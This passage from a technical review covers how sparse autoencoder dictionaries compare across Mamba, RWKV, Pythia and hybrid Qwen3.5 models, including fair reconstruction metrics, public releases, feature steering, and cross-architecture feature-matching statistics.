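Such figures are easy to find for transformers, even for SAEs that no paper describes. The model cards for two SAEs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50* and *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, list the width, L0, explained variance and two automated interpretability scores. To produce these scores, one language model describes a feature and a judge model uses the description in two tests. In the detection test, the judge picks out the passages on which the feature is active. In the fuzzing test, it decides whether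 the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

| Source | Model | Features | L0 | Explained variance | Detection / fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba-130m | 24,576 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | RWKV-4 169M | 24,576 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 24,576 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
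| Nagaraj and colleagues | Mamba-130m | 12,288 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50* | Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 50 | 0.77 | 0.725 / 0.799 |
| *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* | Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 80 | 0.804 | 0.724 / 0.786 |

Qwen3-8B has about sixty times as many parameters as Mamba-130m, so its figures aren't a suitable target for a Mamba dictionary. A closer reference is *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests a type of SAE that needs fewer resources against the standard one. It plots loss recovered and relative error against K for dictionaries of 4,096 features on Pythia-70M, and repeats the main tests on Pythia-160M, the model that Wang and colleagues used. These results provide the transformer side of a comparison, but the matching results for Mamba and RWKV are missing.

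### Conditions for a fair comparison

Mamba-130m and Pythia-160M are a good pair for this test because they were both trained on the Pile, have residual vectors of the same length, and use the same tokenizer. The shared tokenizer matters because L0 and prediction loss are averaged per token. If one model split text into longer tokens, each token would carry more information, and that model's dictionary would have to reconstruct more with the same number of features.

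The two models may still differ in how well they predict text. Gu and Dao reported that a 3-billion-parameter Mamba matched transformers twice its size. A better model may represent more about each token, which could make its activations harder to compress for reasons unrelated to recurrence. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing model sizes or training checkpoints with equal loss.

The layers compared should also be at the same relative depth, because features tend to become more complex in later layers. Mamba's twelfth block is the natural match for Pythia's sixth layer. Nagaraj and colleagues aimed for the midpoint of both models, but the hooks they name are numbered from zero, so their activations come after 13 of Mamba's 24 blocks (54%) and 4 of Pythia-70m's 6 layers (67%).

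The comparison also has to use the same site in each model. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, found that reconstructions of the residual stream consistently raised the model's loss more than reconstructions of a single sublayer's output. This is probably because one sublayer contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output does limited harm. A dictionary on Mamba's block outputs would have the same advantage over one on Pythia's residual stream.

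On Qwen3-8B, explained variance is 0.034 higher at K = 80 than at K = 50, though the two training runs may also have differed in other settings. A comparison that doesn't control for L0 could not distinguish an architectural difference of that size from an effect of sparsity.

There is also no single correct L0 for comparing models. When *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) varied the sparsity penalty on a transformer, accuracy changed smoothly, with no bend to mark a natural level of sparsity. A fair test therefore needs several dictionaries per model, trained at different sparsity levels, so that error can be plotted against L0.

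The same λ can give different L0 values on two models if their activations differ in scale. With perpendicular atoms of length 1, the L1 penalty lowers every activation by λ/2 and removes any smaller than that. Suppose λ = 0.2 and a vector consists of three features with strengths 3, 0.5 and 0.08. The penalty removes the weakest feature and lowers the other two by 0.1 each, which gives an L0 of 2 and a squared error of 0.0264. If another model represents the same content at ten times the scale, the strengths are 30, 5 and 0.8. All three features survive, so L0 is 3, and the squared error is 0.03.

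The second dictionary has slightly higher raw error, but its error relative to the squared length of the vector is 0.003%, compared with 0.29% for the first. It is far more accurate but less sparse, and neither difference comes from how the models process text. Wang and colleagues do not report the scale of Mamba's or Pythia's activations, so readers can infer little from their choice of λ about how sparse each dictionary was.

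Dividing the reconstruction error by the variance of the activations removes the effect of their scale. *Gemma Scope* uses this ratio, called the fraction of variance unexplained. *FineScope* (2025), which uses SAEs to select training data, trains its SAEs to minimize the same ratio so that errors are comparable across layers. Young compares raw errors of 0.000022 and 0.0000056 for state dictionaries on two sizes of Qwen3.5, and concludes that the dictionary on the larger model is not undertrained. That conclusion holds only if the states of the two models vary by similar amounts.

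Explained variance gives more weight to coordinates with high variance. If one of 768 coordinates has a variance of 1,000 and the others have a variance of 1, a dictionary that reconstructs only that coordinate scores 0.57. Equally useful dictionaries can therefore get different scores on two models whose variance is spread differently across coordinates, which is a reason to measure the effect on predictions as well.

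The zeros used as the baseline for loss recovered affect Mamba and Pythia differently. In Wang and colleagues' formulas for Mamba, the gate has no bias term, so a residual vector of zeros produces a gate of zeros. The gate multiplies everything the block has computed, so the block adds nothing to the residual stream, and neither does any later block. The model therefore gives all of its roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability, and its loss on any text is the natural logarithm of 50,000, about 10.8.

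Pythia has learned biases in its layers. Its later layers turn the zeros into some fixed vector and predict the same distribution at every token, which may be better or worse than uniform guessing. Suppose a reconstruction raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2 in both models:

| Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 8.0 | 96.0% |
| 10.8 (Mamba) | 97.4% |
| 15.0 | 98.3% |

The increase in loss is the same in every row. Using the mean activation instead of zeros changes the baseline but doesn't make it equal across models. The increase in loss is safer to compare, ideally together with each model's original loss.

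Even with all of this fixed, one dictionary may reconstruct better because it had a better training recipe. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a similar problem with transcoders, which predict a sublayer's output from its input. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2-small and two Pythia models, whereas *Gemma Scope* found them strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. According to the review, researchers can confound such comparisons by tuning the recipe on their own method. Researchers developed the standard SAE settings on transformers, so Mamba could be at a disadvantage unless they tune the learning rate and penalty for it separately.

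Dead features can distort a comparison too. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, first found that SAEs with a plain ReLU encoder had little feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. With improved training, this type of SAE had the most absorption, and *SAEBench* attributed the earlier result to a high share of dead features.

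*DifFRACT* (2026) compares SAEs with transcoders in an image-generating model. For each of six sites, it trains three dictionaries of each kind with increasing sparsity penalties, keeps the architecture and training setup identical, and compares the errors at equal L0. Using the same design to compare dictionaries trained on Mamba with dictionaries trained on Pythia would show whether they reconstruct equally well on those two models.

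Wang and colleagues have already trained the dictionaries needed for this comparison. To check that their correlations did not depend on λ, they repeated the experiment with λ at half and at twice its usual value, which is enough for a three-point curve for each model. Their TopK dictionaries would be even simpler to compare, if K was the same for both models. The remaining step is to run these dictionaries on held-out text and record the error, the L0 and the increase in loss.

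### Public code and weights

Other researchers could make these measurements if trained dictionaries were available, because the code already exists. Phylliida's *Mamba Lens* adapts TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and editing activations, to Mamba. TransformerLens has since added its own support for the first version of Mamba, according to its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.mamba* module.

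Three projects offer code for training SAEs on Mamba:

- **mamba-sae**, which joelburget (2023), in *Training and evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Mamba*, built on the SAELens library. It includes a script for searching over training settings. Its last update was in December 2024, and its instructions mention no results or weights.
- **sae-k-sparse-mamba**, a copy of Phylliida's project that the non-profit FAR AI hosts as AlignmentResearch's *K-Sparse Autoencoders for Mamba*. It trains a TopK SAE for every layer at once and computes activations as it goes, which avoids storing them on disk. It can also revive dead features. The examples in its instructions use Pythia and Llama, not Mamba, and a test of how reconstructions affect the model's predictions is still on its to-do list.
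- **recurrentlens**, an early-stage package from 2026 for Mamba and Mamba-2. It covers training, steering and feature displays.

The first two repositories are too small to contain a dictionary of the size Wang and colleagues used. They are 63.5 and 126 kilobytes, while the decoder alone would take about 38 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

The developer of recurrentlens plans to release dictionaries with 16,384 features for blocks 2, 6 and 10 of Mamba-130m, along with their L0, reconstruction error and loss recovered. The dictionaries were due with version 0.1.1, but the page for that version still lists them as planned. The package's default site is the block's output projection, which its documentation treats as an analogue of the residual stream. Figures from this site will probably look better than those from the residual stream, for the reason that *Gemma Scope* gives. All three blocks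 are in the first half of the model.

The Hugging Face upload *mamba-sae*, by amantimalsina, is an autoencoder for Mamba-130m, but its description gives little more than the model's name and a version number. Without the layer, width or training settings, it is of little use for a comparison. Young has released code and checkpoints for dictionaries on recurrent states, but these cannot substitute for residual-stream dictionaries. In September 2026, Nagaraj and colleagues still cited the lack of robust public SAEs for Mamba's middle layers as their reason for training one.

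## What do dictionaries trained on hybrid models show?

Far more public dictionaries exist for hybrid models than for Mamba or RWKV. Most of the hybrid dictionaries come from a single release by the Qwen team, described in *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team used the same recipe to train dictionaries on Qwen3, a family of transformers, and Qwen3.5, a family of hybrids, so the release is the closest thing so far to a matched set for comparing the two architectures. However, the team published no reconstruction figures, and every application for which it names the model uses a transformer. The measurements on hybrids come from smaller, independent projects.

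### The Qwen-Scope dictionaries

The release consists of 14 sets of TopK SAEs for seven models. Each set has one SAE per layer, which makes 544 in total, 320 of them on hybrids. Six of the seven models form pairs with the same residual width:

| Transformer | Hybrid | Residual width | Layers | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 28 and 24 | 32,768 (K = 50 or 100) |
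| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 36 and 32 | 65,536 (K = 50 or 100) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 48 and 40 | 32,768 (K = 50); 131,072 (K = 100) |
| None | Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 64 | 81,920 (K = 50 or 100) |

The two A3B models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The team trained the SAEs on base models, except for Qwen3.5-27B, which had already been post-trained. Post-training is therefore a confound in comparisons with the 27B model, but not in comparisons within the three pairs.

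In each pair, the hybrid is also somewhat larger and has fewer layers. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens sampled from the corresponding model's pretraining data, so the text differs too. If a Qwen3.5 dictionary reconstructed better than its Qwen3 counterpart, the cause could be the architecture, the model's training or the text used for the SAE.

The amount of SAE training data is probably a smaller concern. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs of about the same width on Qwen3-8B, using from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Loss recovered rose only from 0.984 to 0.989, at an L0 of about 86. As explained earlier, loss recovered is a lenient measure, so the features themselves could differ more than this small increase suggests.

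Deng and colleagues report that almost all the released SAEs have a negligible number of dead features, but they don't give explained variance or loss recovered for any model. Qwen's model card for the Qwen3.5-2B set with K = 50 lists only the site, sizes and sparsity.

### Extreme activations distort the comparison

The only difference Deng and colleagues report between the models is how often activations have an extremely large norm (vector length). These outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. Deng and colleagues removed them before training, for the same reason that Wang and colleagues left out the start token.

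Earlier research on transformers links these "massive activations" to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. A model with fewer attention layers might depend less on such activations, which would fit the observation. But the third Qwen3 model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is also a transformer and was not among the worst cases. Without counts for each model, this is only weak evidence of an architectural difference.

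Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the outliers have a large effect on explained variance in ten transformers. They also tested six of the Qwen-Scope SAEs on Qwen3-8B, using Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. They tried several cutoffs for extreme activations because the Qwen-Scope team had not published its own. The last column below excludes the roughly 0.8% of activations whose norm was more than five times the median.

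| Layer | K | Explained variance, all tokens | Explained variance, without extreme activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | −0.02 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 100 | −0.10 | 0.79 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

In layer 7, the SAEs do worse than always predicting the mean when evaluated on all tokens together, because their training data contained no extreme activations. In layer 30, the same kind of SAE seems excellent when extreme activations are included, but not when they are removed. The last column is the better measure of how well these dictionaries represent ordinary text.

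This is an extreme case of the weighting problem described earlier, because massive activations put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan split the unexplained share of the variance into two parts:

unexplained = w × (unexplained along the main direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

Here w is the share of all variance that lies along the main direction. If a dictionary reconstructs that direction perfectly and misses 30% of the remaining variance, its explained variance is 0.997 when w = 0.99 and 0.709 when w = 0.03.

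A transformer with many massive activations could therefore get a much higher score than a hybrid with few, or a much lower one if its SAE had been trained without them. The score also depends on the length of the test passages. First tokens, where the massive activations tend to occur, make up a larger share of short passages. When Delisle and Tan tested a public SAE on Pythia-160M, explained variance fell from 0.976 on 128-token passages to 0.881 on 2,049-token passages, although reconstruction outside the main direction was slightly better on the long passages.

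A fair test of the Qwen pairs would use the same passages for both models and separately report the error outside the main direction. The weights are public, so the test requires no new training.

### Measurements on Qwen3.5

Two independent projects have published reconstruction figures for Qwen3.5. The larger one accompanies *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for making models refuse harmful requests. The model card *REINS-SAE* describes SAEs for every layer of Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 350 million tokens per layer. Most of that text came from the Pile and about a seventh from two safety datasets.

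The other project, *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, is a single dictionary trained on 200 million tokens of educational web pages.

| Source | Model | Layers | Features | L0 | Reconstruction | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *REINS-SAE* | Qwen3.5-2B | Average of 24 | 16,384 | About 128 | 9.52% error | 0.33% |
| *REINS-SAE* | Qwen3.5-4B | Average of 32 | 20,480 | About 128 | 10.98% error | 0.60% |
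| *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* | Qwen3.5-4B | 18 | 40,960 | 128 | About 0.87 explained variance | 0.02% |

The errors in the first two rows are normalised squared errors. If they are normalised by variance, which the card does not specify, they correspond to explained variance of 0.90 and 0.89. Reconstruction in the third row remains good on different text, with explained variance of 0.866 on Python code and fragments of reasoning. Only 61% of the features were active on those prompts, but nearly all were active on the training text, so the lower figure doesn't mean the rest are dead.

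These scores are higher than the Qwen3-8B scores without extreme activations, but they are not evidence that hybrids are easier to reconstruct. The Qwen3.5 SAEs use 128 active features for a residual vector of 2,048 or 2,560 dimensions, which is one feature for every 16 to 20 dimensions, compared with one for every 41 or 82 in the Qwen3-8B SAEs. The Qwen3.5 cards also don't mention removing extreme activations, so their scores may contain the distortion just described.

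The figures show that ordinary TopK methods work on a hybrid's residual stream, with few dead features and moderate error. Only transformer results are available for how reconstructions affect predictions. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which tests a new kind of encoder, reports scores of 0.991 to 0.993 for SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged.

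### What the Qwen team did with its dictionaries

Deng and colleagues mostly present their SAEs as tools for developing models. Their experiments provide evidence about residual-stream features in Qwen3, but none of them uses a hybrid model.

Their steering examples are two case studies on Qwen3 models. In one, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and suppressing a strongly active Chinese-language feature removed the mixing. In the other, activating a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. These two chosen examples show that such interventions can work, but they don't establish how often.

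The toxicity experiment is more systematic. For each of 13 languages, the team used 4,000 examples to find features that are active more often on toxic than on clean text, and tested them on 1,000 others. The classifier labels a text toxic if any selected feature is active at any token, with no further training. On English, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) exceeded 0.90 in the best layer of both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the team picked the best layer using the test results, but a layer chosen using the first 4,000 examples usually did almost as well. Features found in English worked less well on distant languages such as Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

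To reduce unwanted language switching, the team added a penalty during fine-tuning for activating the features of a language that should not appear. With the larger of two training sets, the share of responses containing unexpected Chinese changed as follows:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Comparison method with a penalty | Penalty on SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
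| Qwen3-8B | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |

The SAE method clearly helped the small model, but on the larger one, for Chinese, it was barely better than the comparison method. It helped more with Korean, where the share fell from 0.43% to 0.07% on Qwen3-8B. The full experiment covered five models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families, none of them hybrids.

Two further applications change how a model is trained. For safety training, the team used SAEs on Qwen3-8B to find safety-related features that existing examples didn't activate, and generated examples to activate them. After fine-tuning on 4,000 real and 4,000 generated examples, the model handled 77.75% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly, compared with 72.00% when the generated examples didn't target particular features. In reinforcement learning on three Qwen3 models, the team steered one answer in each group to repeat itself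 endlessly, so that the model would learn to avoid repetition. Repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary training, but scores on an instruction-following benchmark were 0.7 to 2.1 points lower than before reinforcement learning.

The benchmark analysis uses features to estimate whether a benchmark contains redundant questions. If a few questions activate most of the features that the whole benchmark activates, the others probably add little. Across 17 benchmarks, this estimate had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a direct measure of redundancy, based on how well small subsets of questions ranked 26 model checkpoints. Deng and colleagues do not identify the model whose features they used, so this result can't count as evidence about hybrids either.

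### Steering a hybrid

Ding and colleagues provide the main evidence that residual-stream features affect the behaviour of a hybrid. They built 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as a question about money laundering framed as advice on film crowdfunding. Without steering, Qwen3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 90.3% of them. The rate is high partly because they revised requests that had failed to produce a harmful answer from this model.

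For each request, the method lets the model begin its answer and uses gradients to find the features that most support that beginning. It then generates the answer again with those features set to zero at every token. During the first few tokens, it also adds features that are typically active when the model writes a refusal, chosen in advance by comparing refusals with neutral answers and with the model's own harmful answers.

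On both Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, this reduced harmful answers substantially and produced more coherent refusals than earlier SAE steering methods. Some of those methods had seemed to make the model safer only because its text became incoherent. Both models largely kept their general ability, as measured on two question-answering benchmarks.

These interventions change the residual stream, which both kinds of layer read. The result therefore shows that the features have causal effects, but not that those effects pass through the recurrent states. Ding and colleagues evaluated only hybrids, so their result also doesn't show whether a hybrid is easier or harder to steer than a transformer.

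*Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* reports smaller tests with more mixed results. Its developer looked for features active near words such as "however" and "wait", then removed the top-ranked one while the model continued three prompts. This changed the text by 16% to 23%, but without the same test on randomly chosen features, it is hard to tell whether this feature matters more than others. Tripling the feature's activation changed none of the continuations, and increasing it tenfold changed only one.

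On 50 grade-school mathematics problems, amplifying the five highest-ranked features lowered accuracy from 88% to 80%. The developer then selected features by comparing correct and wrong answers. Steering with these features corrected three or four of the six problems the model had failed, but caused enough new errors to lower overall accuracy by 6 to 8 points.

The same kind of feature seemed more useful as a reward signal. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on 100 problems was 76% with a reward based on SAE features, 74% with a reward for correct answers alone, and 65% when the extra reward came from a single direction in the residual stream. The difference between 76% and 74% is two problems in one training run. A longer run with the SAE reward raised accuracy on 500 problems from 64% to 83%, but the card describes no equally long run without that reward, so we don't know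 how much of the gain came from the SAE.

### After a Gated DeltaNet layer and after an attention layer

No published study appears to have compared dictionaries by layer type within a hybrid. Deng and colleagues treat all layers of Qwen3.5 alike. The *REINS-SAE* card gives averages over all layers, but according to the card, the accompanying paper reports the error for each layer. Someone could group those errors by layer type, but the result would be hard to interpret.

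The difficulty is that the residual stream mixes the contributions of all earlier layers. In Qwen3.5-4B, every fourth layer uses attention (layers 3, 7, 11 and so on, numbered from zero), and each layer also has a feed-forward sublayer. Suppose, for simplicity, that the token embedding and every sublayer output contribute equally to the variance. The residual stream then has this composition:

| Source of variance | After layer 18 (Gated DeltaNet) | After layer 19 (attention) |
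|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet outputs | 38% | 37% |
| Attention outputs | 10% | 12% |
| Feed-forward outputs | 49% | 49% |
| Token embedding | 3% | 2% |

The two dictionaries would have almost the same task. If the second one completely failed to reconstruct the output of layer 19's attention, its explained variance would fall by only about 0.02. Real outputs vary in size and overlap, so the true shares will differ, but the residual stream will still carry a lot of content from earlier layers past each layer.

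Neuronpedia (2026), a site for browsing features, lists a public dictionary by David Chanin for layer 11 of Qwen3.5-0.8B and one by Decode Research for layer 15 of Qwen3.5-4B. Both come after attention layers, while the layer 18 dictionary described above comes after a Gated DeltaNet layer. The three dictionaries also differ in depth and training method, so comparing their scores would not isolate the effect of layer type.

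Training SAEs on each sublayer's output before it enters the residual stream would separate the sublayers' contributions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes separate SAEs for the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs of the transformer Qwen3-4B. Explained variance was high for the first two but notably lower for feed-forward outputs in the middle layers. In a hybrid, the same design would give each Gated DeltaNet output and each attention output its own dictionary. Comparing an attention layer with the layers just before and after it would limit the effect of depth.

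Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) isolates one sublayer, the feed-forward part of layer 16. Its features describe what that sublayer computes from the residual stream, not what the recurrent part of the layer retrieves from its state.

The existing Qwen-Scope dictionaries could help show, without further training, which features depend mainly on recurrent layers and which on attention. Before the TopK step, a feature's activation is a linear function of the residual vector plus a bias, so it splits exactly into one term for each sublayer, plus terms for the embedding and bias. For example, a feature with a value of 6 might get 3 from Gated DeltaNet layers, 1 from attention layers, 1.5 from feed-forward sublayers and 0.5 from the embedding and bias. Averaging these terms over many tokens would show how much each type of layer usually contributes to a feature.

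The split covers only direct contributions. For example, a Gated DeltaNet layer might bring a name forward from an earlier token, and a feed-forward sublayer might then turn it into a fact about that person. The feature for the fact would get its activation from the feed-forward sublayer, even though it depended on the recurrent layer. Finding this dependence would require removing the recurrent layer's output and rerunning the rest of the model.

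### Hybrids other than Qwen3.5

There appear to be no public SAEs for Jamba, Nemotron-H or Falcon-H1, three other hybrid families that combine Mamba-style layers with attention. Nemotron-H would be convenient for separating the effects of different layer types, because each layer performs only one kind of computation. According to *Nemotron-H* (2025), about 8% of its layers are self-attention, and the rest alternate between Mamba-2 and feed-forward layers. The change in the residual stream across a layer is therefore the output of that one computation.

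Even there, attention layers sit at fixed depths, so the effects of layer type and position can't be fully separated. Converting a transformer into a hybrid allows a more controlled comparison. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes such a model by a list of the layers that keep full attention, while all others use linear attention. Researchers could make two hybrids from the same transformer with different lists, then train dictionaries at a layer that uses attention in one model and a recurrent state in the other. The depth and the original weights would be the same, although the conversion itself might change the features.

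## Do Mamba, RWKV and Pythia learn the same features?

Mamba and Pythia share many features, in the sense that these features are active on the same tokens with similar strength in both models. Wang and colleagues searched their Mamba-130m dictionaries for the best match to each Pythia-160M feature and found an average correlation of 0.681. The same search in another Pythia model, trained separately, gave 0.725, so switching to Mamba lowered the average by only 0.044 more than retraining the transformer did. The closest matches are mostly features for single tokens. RWKV's features matched Pythia's less well.

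### How the match score works

The score is the *max pairwise Pearson correlation* (MPPC). To compute it, researchers run both models on the same text and record how active every feature is at every token. Mamba-130m and Pythia-160M split text into the same tokens, so the two sets of records line up. For feature i of Pythia, the score is:

ρ_i = max over j of E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

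Here v_i is the activation of the Pythia feature, v_j is the activation of Mamba feature j, μ and σ are each feature's mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over all tokens. The fraction is the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion and is close to 0 if they are unrelated. The score is the Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

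For example, suppose the text has six tokens and Mamba has three features:

| Feature | Activations at the six tokens | Correlation with the Pythia feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia feature | 0, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0 | |
| Mamba feature A | 0, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0 | 0.71 |
| Mamba feature B | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.88 |
| Mamba feature C | 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.29 |

The Pythia feature and feature A both have a mean of 1. The products of their deviations from the mean add up to 10, and each feature's squared deviations add up to 14, so their correlation is 10/14, or 0.71. The Pythia feature's MPPC is 0.88, its correlation with feature B.

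Feature B has the higher correlation even though it is active on only one of the two tokens that activate the Pythia feature, while feature A is active on both. Correlation gives most weight to the strongest activations, so two features that respond to the same tokens can still get a mediocre score if different tokens activate them most strongly. Multiplying all of feature B's activations by ten would leave its correlation at 0.88, so the differences in scale that make raw reconstruction errors hard to compare don't affect correlations.

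A Mamba feature that copied a Pythia feature exactly, but one token later, would usually score about zero. Mamba's convolution can delay information by one token, so some matches between Mamba and Pythia may score low. A comparison between two Pythia models would not lose matches this way, because Pythia has no such convolution.

### The main comparison

Wang and colleagues ran the models on a million tokens from SlimPajama, an open collection of mixed text. They compared each of the 294,912 features in the 12 Pythia dictionaries with all 589,824 features in the 24 Mamba dictionaries, so the match for a Pythia feature could be in any Mamba layer.

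The highest of 589,824 correlations will be above zero even if the features are unrelated. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the Mamba dictionaries with random ones with the same number of features and the same sparsity. They repeated this 16 times and estimated that the average score of a random dictionary has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.196. A score above 0.196 rules out chance, but it doesn't show how close the match is to the best one could expect.

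Two seed comparisons give a better idea of that. One compared features from two Pythia models with different random seeds, which change the initial weights and the order of the training data. The other compared features from two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia model.

| Pythia's features compared with | Average MPPC |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a second Pythia model | 0.725 |
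| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs | Probably below 0.196 |

Even two sets of SAEs on the same model are far from a perfect match. The Mamba average is 0.319 below 1. If the losses add up, retraining the SAEs accounts for 0.194 of this (61%), retraining the language model for 0.081 (25%), and changing the architecture for 0.044 (14%). Most of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba therefore comes from the instability of SAEs.

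The 0.044 also includes the effects of differences other than attention versus recurrence. Mamba-130m and Pythia-160M have different training settings, and Pythia-160M has about 30 million more parameters because it doesn't share weights between its input and output embeddings.

The comparison favours Mamba because each Pythia feature is matched against twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the second Pythia model, and extra candidates can only raise the maximum. The advantage is probably small, since neighbouring layers share many features, but the true gap may be somewhat larger than 0.044. Searching only every second Mamba layer would equalise the number of candidates.

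More than 55% of Pythia's features have an MPPC above 0.7, and more than a quarter exceed 0.95. A quarter of the features in the 12 dictionaries is about 74,000, but fewer of them are distinct. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so the same feature can appear in several dictionaries and be counted each time. Dead features have no variance, so their correlation is undefined, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they handle these features in the averages.

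### Neurons match much less well

Mamba has no exact counterpart to the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward sublayers. Wang and colleagues used the activations after Mamba's SiLU nonlinearities as the nearest equivalent and compared them with Pythia's neurons. The average MPPC was 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline. Fewer than 15% of the neurons scored above 0.4.

In their preprint, Wang and colleagues described the neurons as showing almost no sign of similarity. That is too strong, because 0.291 is well above the random baseline they added for the published version. Still, neurons are clearly a worse unit for comparing these models than SAE features are. Part of the gap may arise because the neurons are inside the layers, while the SAE features come from the residual stream. Comparing the 768 raw values of each model's residual stream would test the effect of the SAE alone.

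### Differences for individual features

An average can hide features that match well in one model and badly in the other, so Wang and colleagues subtracted each Pythia feature's score in the second Pythia model from its score in Mamba. The difference was between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90% of the features, and within 0.05 of zero for more than 60%. They conclude that the features in this last group are consistently present despite the change of architecture.

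That conclusion is too broad, because two low scores can differ as little as two high ones. A feature that scores 0.97 in Mamba and 0.98 in the second Pythia model has a difference of −0.01 and is present in both. A feature that scores 0.15 and 0.16 has the same difference but no good match in either model. Counting the features that have both a small difference and high scores would give a better estimate of how many are present in both models.

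The range extends much further below zero than above it. A feature with a difference of −0.23 might score 0.80 in the second Pythia model and 0.57 in Mamba. Features like this are the first place to look for something that Mamba represents differently.

### Robustness tests

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with different SAE settings, text and model sizes. Each row in the table below changes one thing from the main run. The retraining gap is the drop from a second set of SAEs on the same model to a second Pythia model, and the architecture gap is the further drop to Mamba.

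| Test | Same model, new SAEs | Second Pythia model | Mamba | Retraining gap | Architecture gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run (λ = 0.0002, 24,576 features, SlimPajama) | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 0.081 | 0.044 |
| λ = 0.0001 | 0.800 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.083 | 0.044 |
| λ = 0.0004 | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.067 | 0.046 |
| 49,152 features | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 0.062 | 0.032 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
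| OpenWebText | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| 2.8-billion-parameter models | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.031 | 0.055 |

The three averages are in the same order in every row, and Mamba is never more than 0.055 below the second Pythia model. This is the best evidence that the main result doesn't depend on one choice of settings.

The averages are less stable. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.0004 increased the Mamba average by 0.047, slightly more than the gap between architectures in the main run. A sparser dictionary can therefore get a higher match score without any change in the language models. Differences in sparsity could explain some of the gap between Mamba and RWKV.

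The OpenWebText row is the main result of the October 2024 preprint, in which Wang and colleagues reported averages of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81, with more than 30% of Pythia's features above 0.95. For the conference version, they moved the main run to SlimPajama and kept the old figures as one of three tests on different datasets. The change roughly doubled the architecture gap. The caption for these tests refers to training datasets, so it is unclear whether they trained new SAEs for each dataset or only ran the existing ones on different text.

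In the GitHub row, the average for new SAEs on the same model is 0.806, identical to the main run, which is odd because the other two averages rose by about 0.06. If someone copied the 0.806 from the main run by mistake, the true retraining gap on code is probably larger than 0.024. This row is therefore poor evidence that architecture matters more than retraining.

The same question arises for the 2.8-billion-parameter models, though their numbers contain no obvious error. All three averages are higher than in the small models, but the architecture gap is 0.055 and the retraining gap is only 0.031. On the additive split used above, architecture accounts for 26% of the distance from a perfect match and retraining for 15%. Taken at face value, this suggests that architecture matters more than retraining in larger models, which is the opposite of what the main run found.

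### The second Pythia model at 2.8 billion parameters

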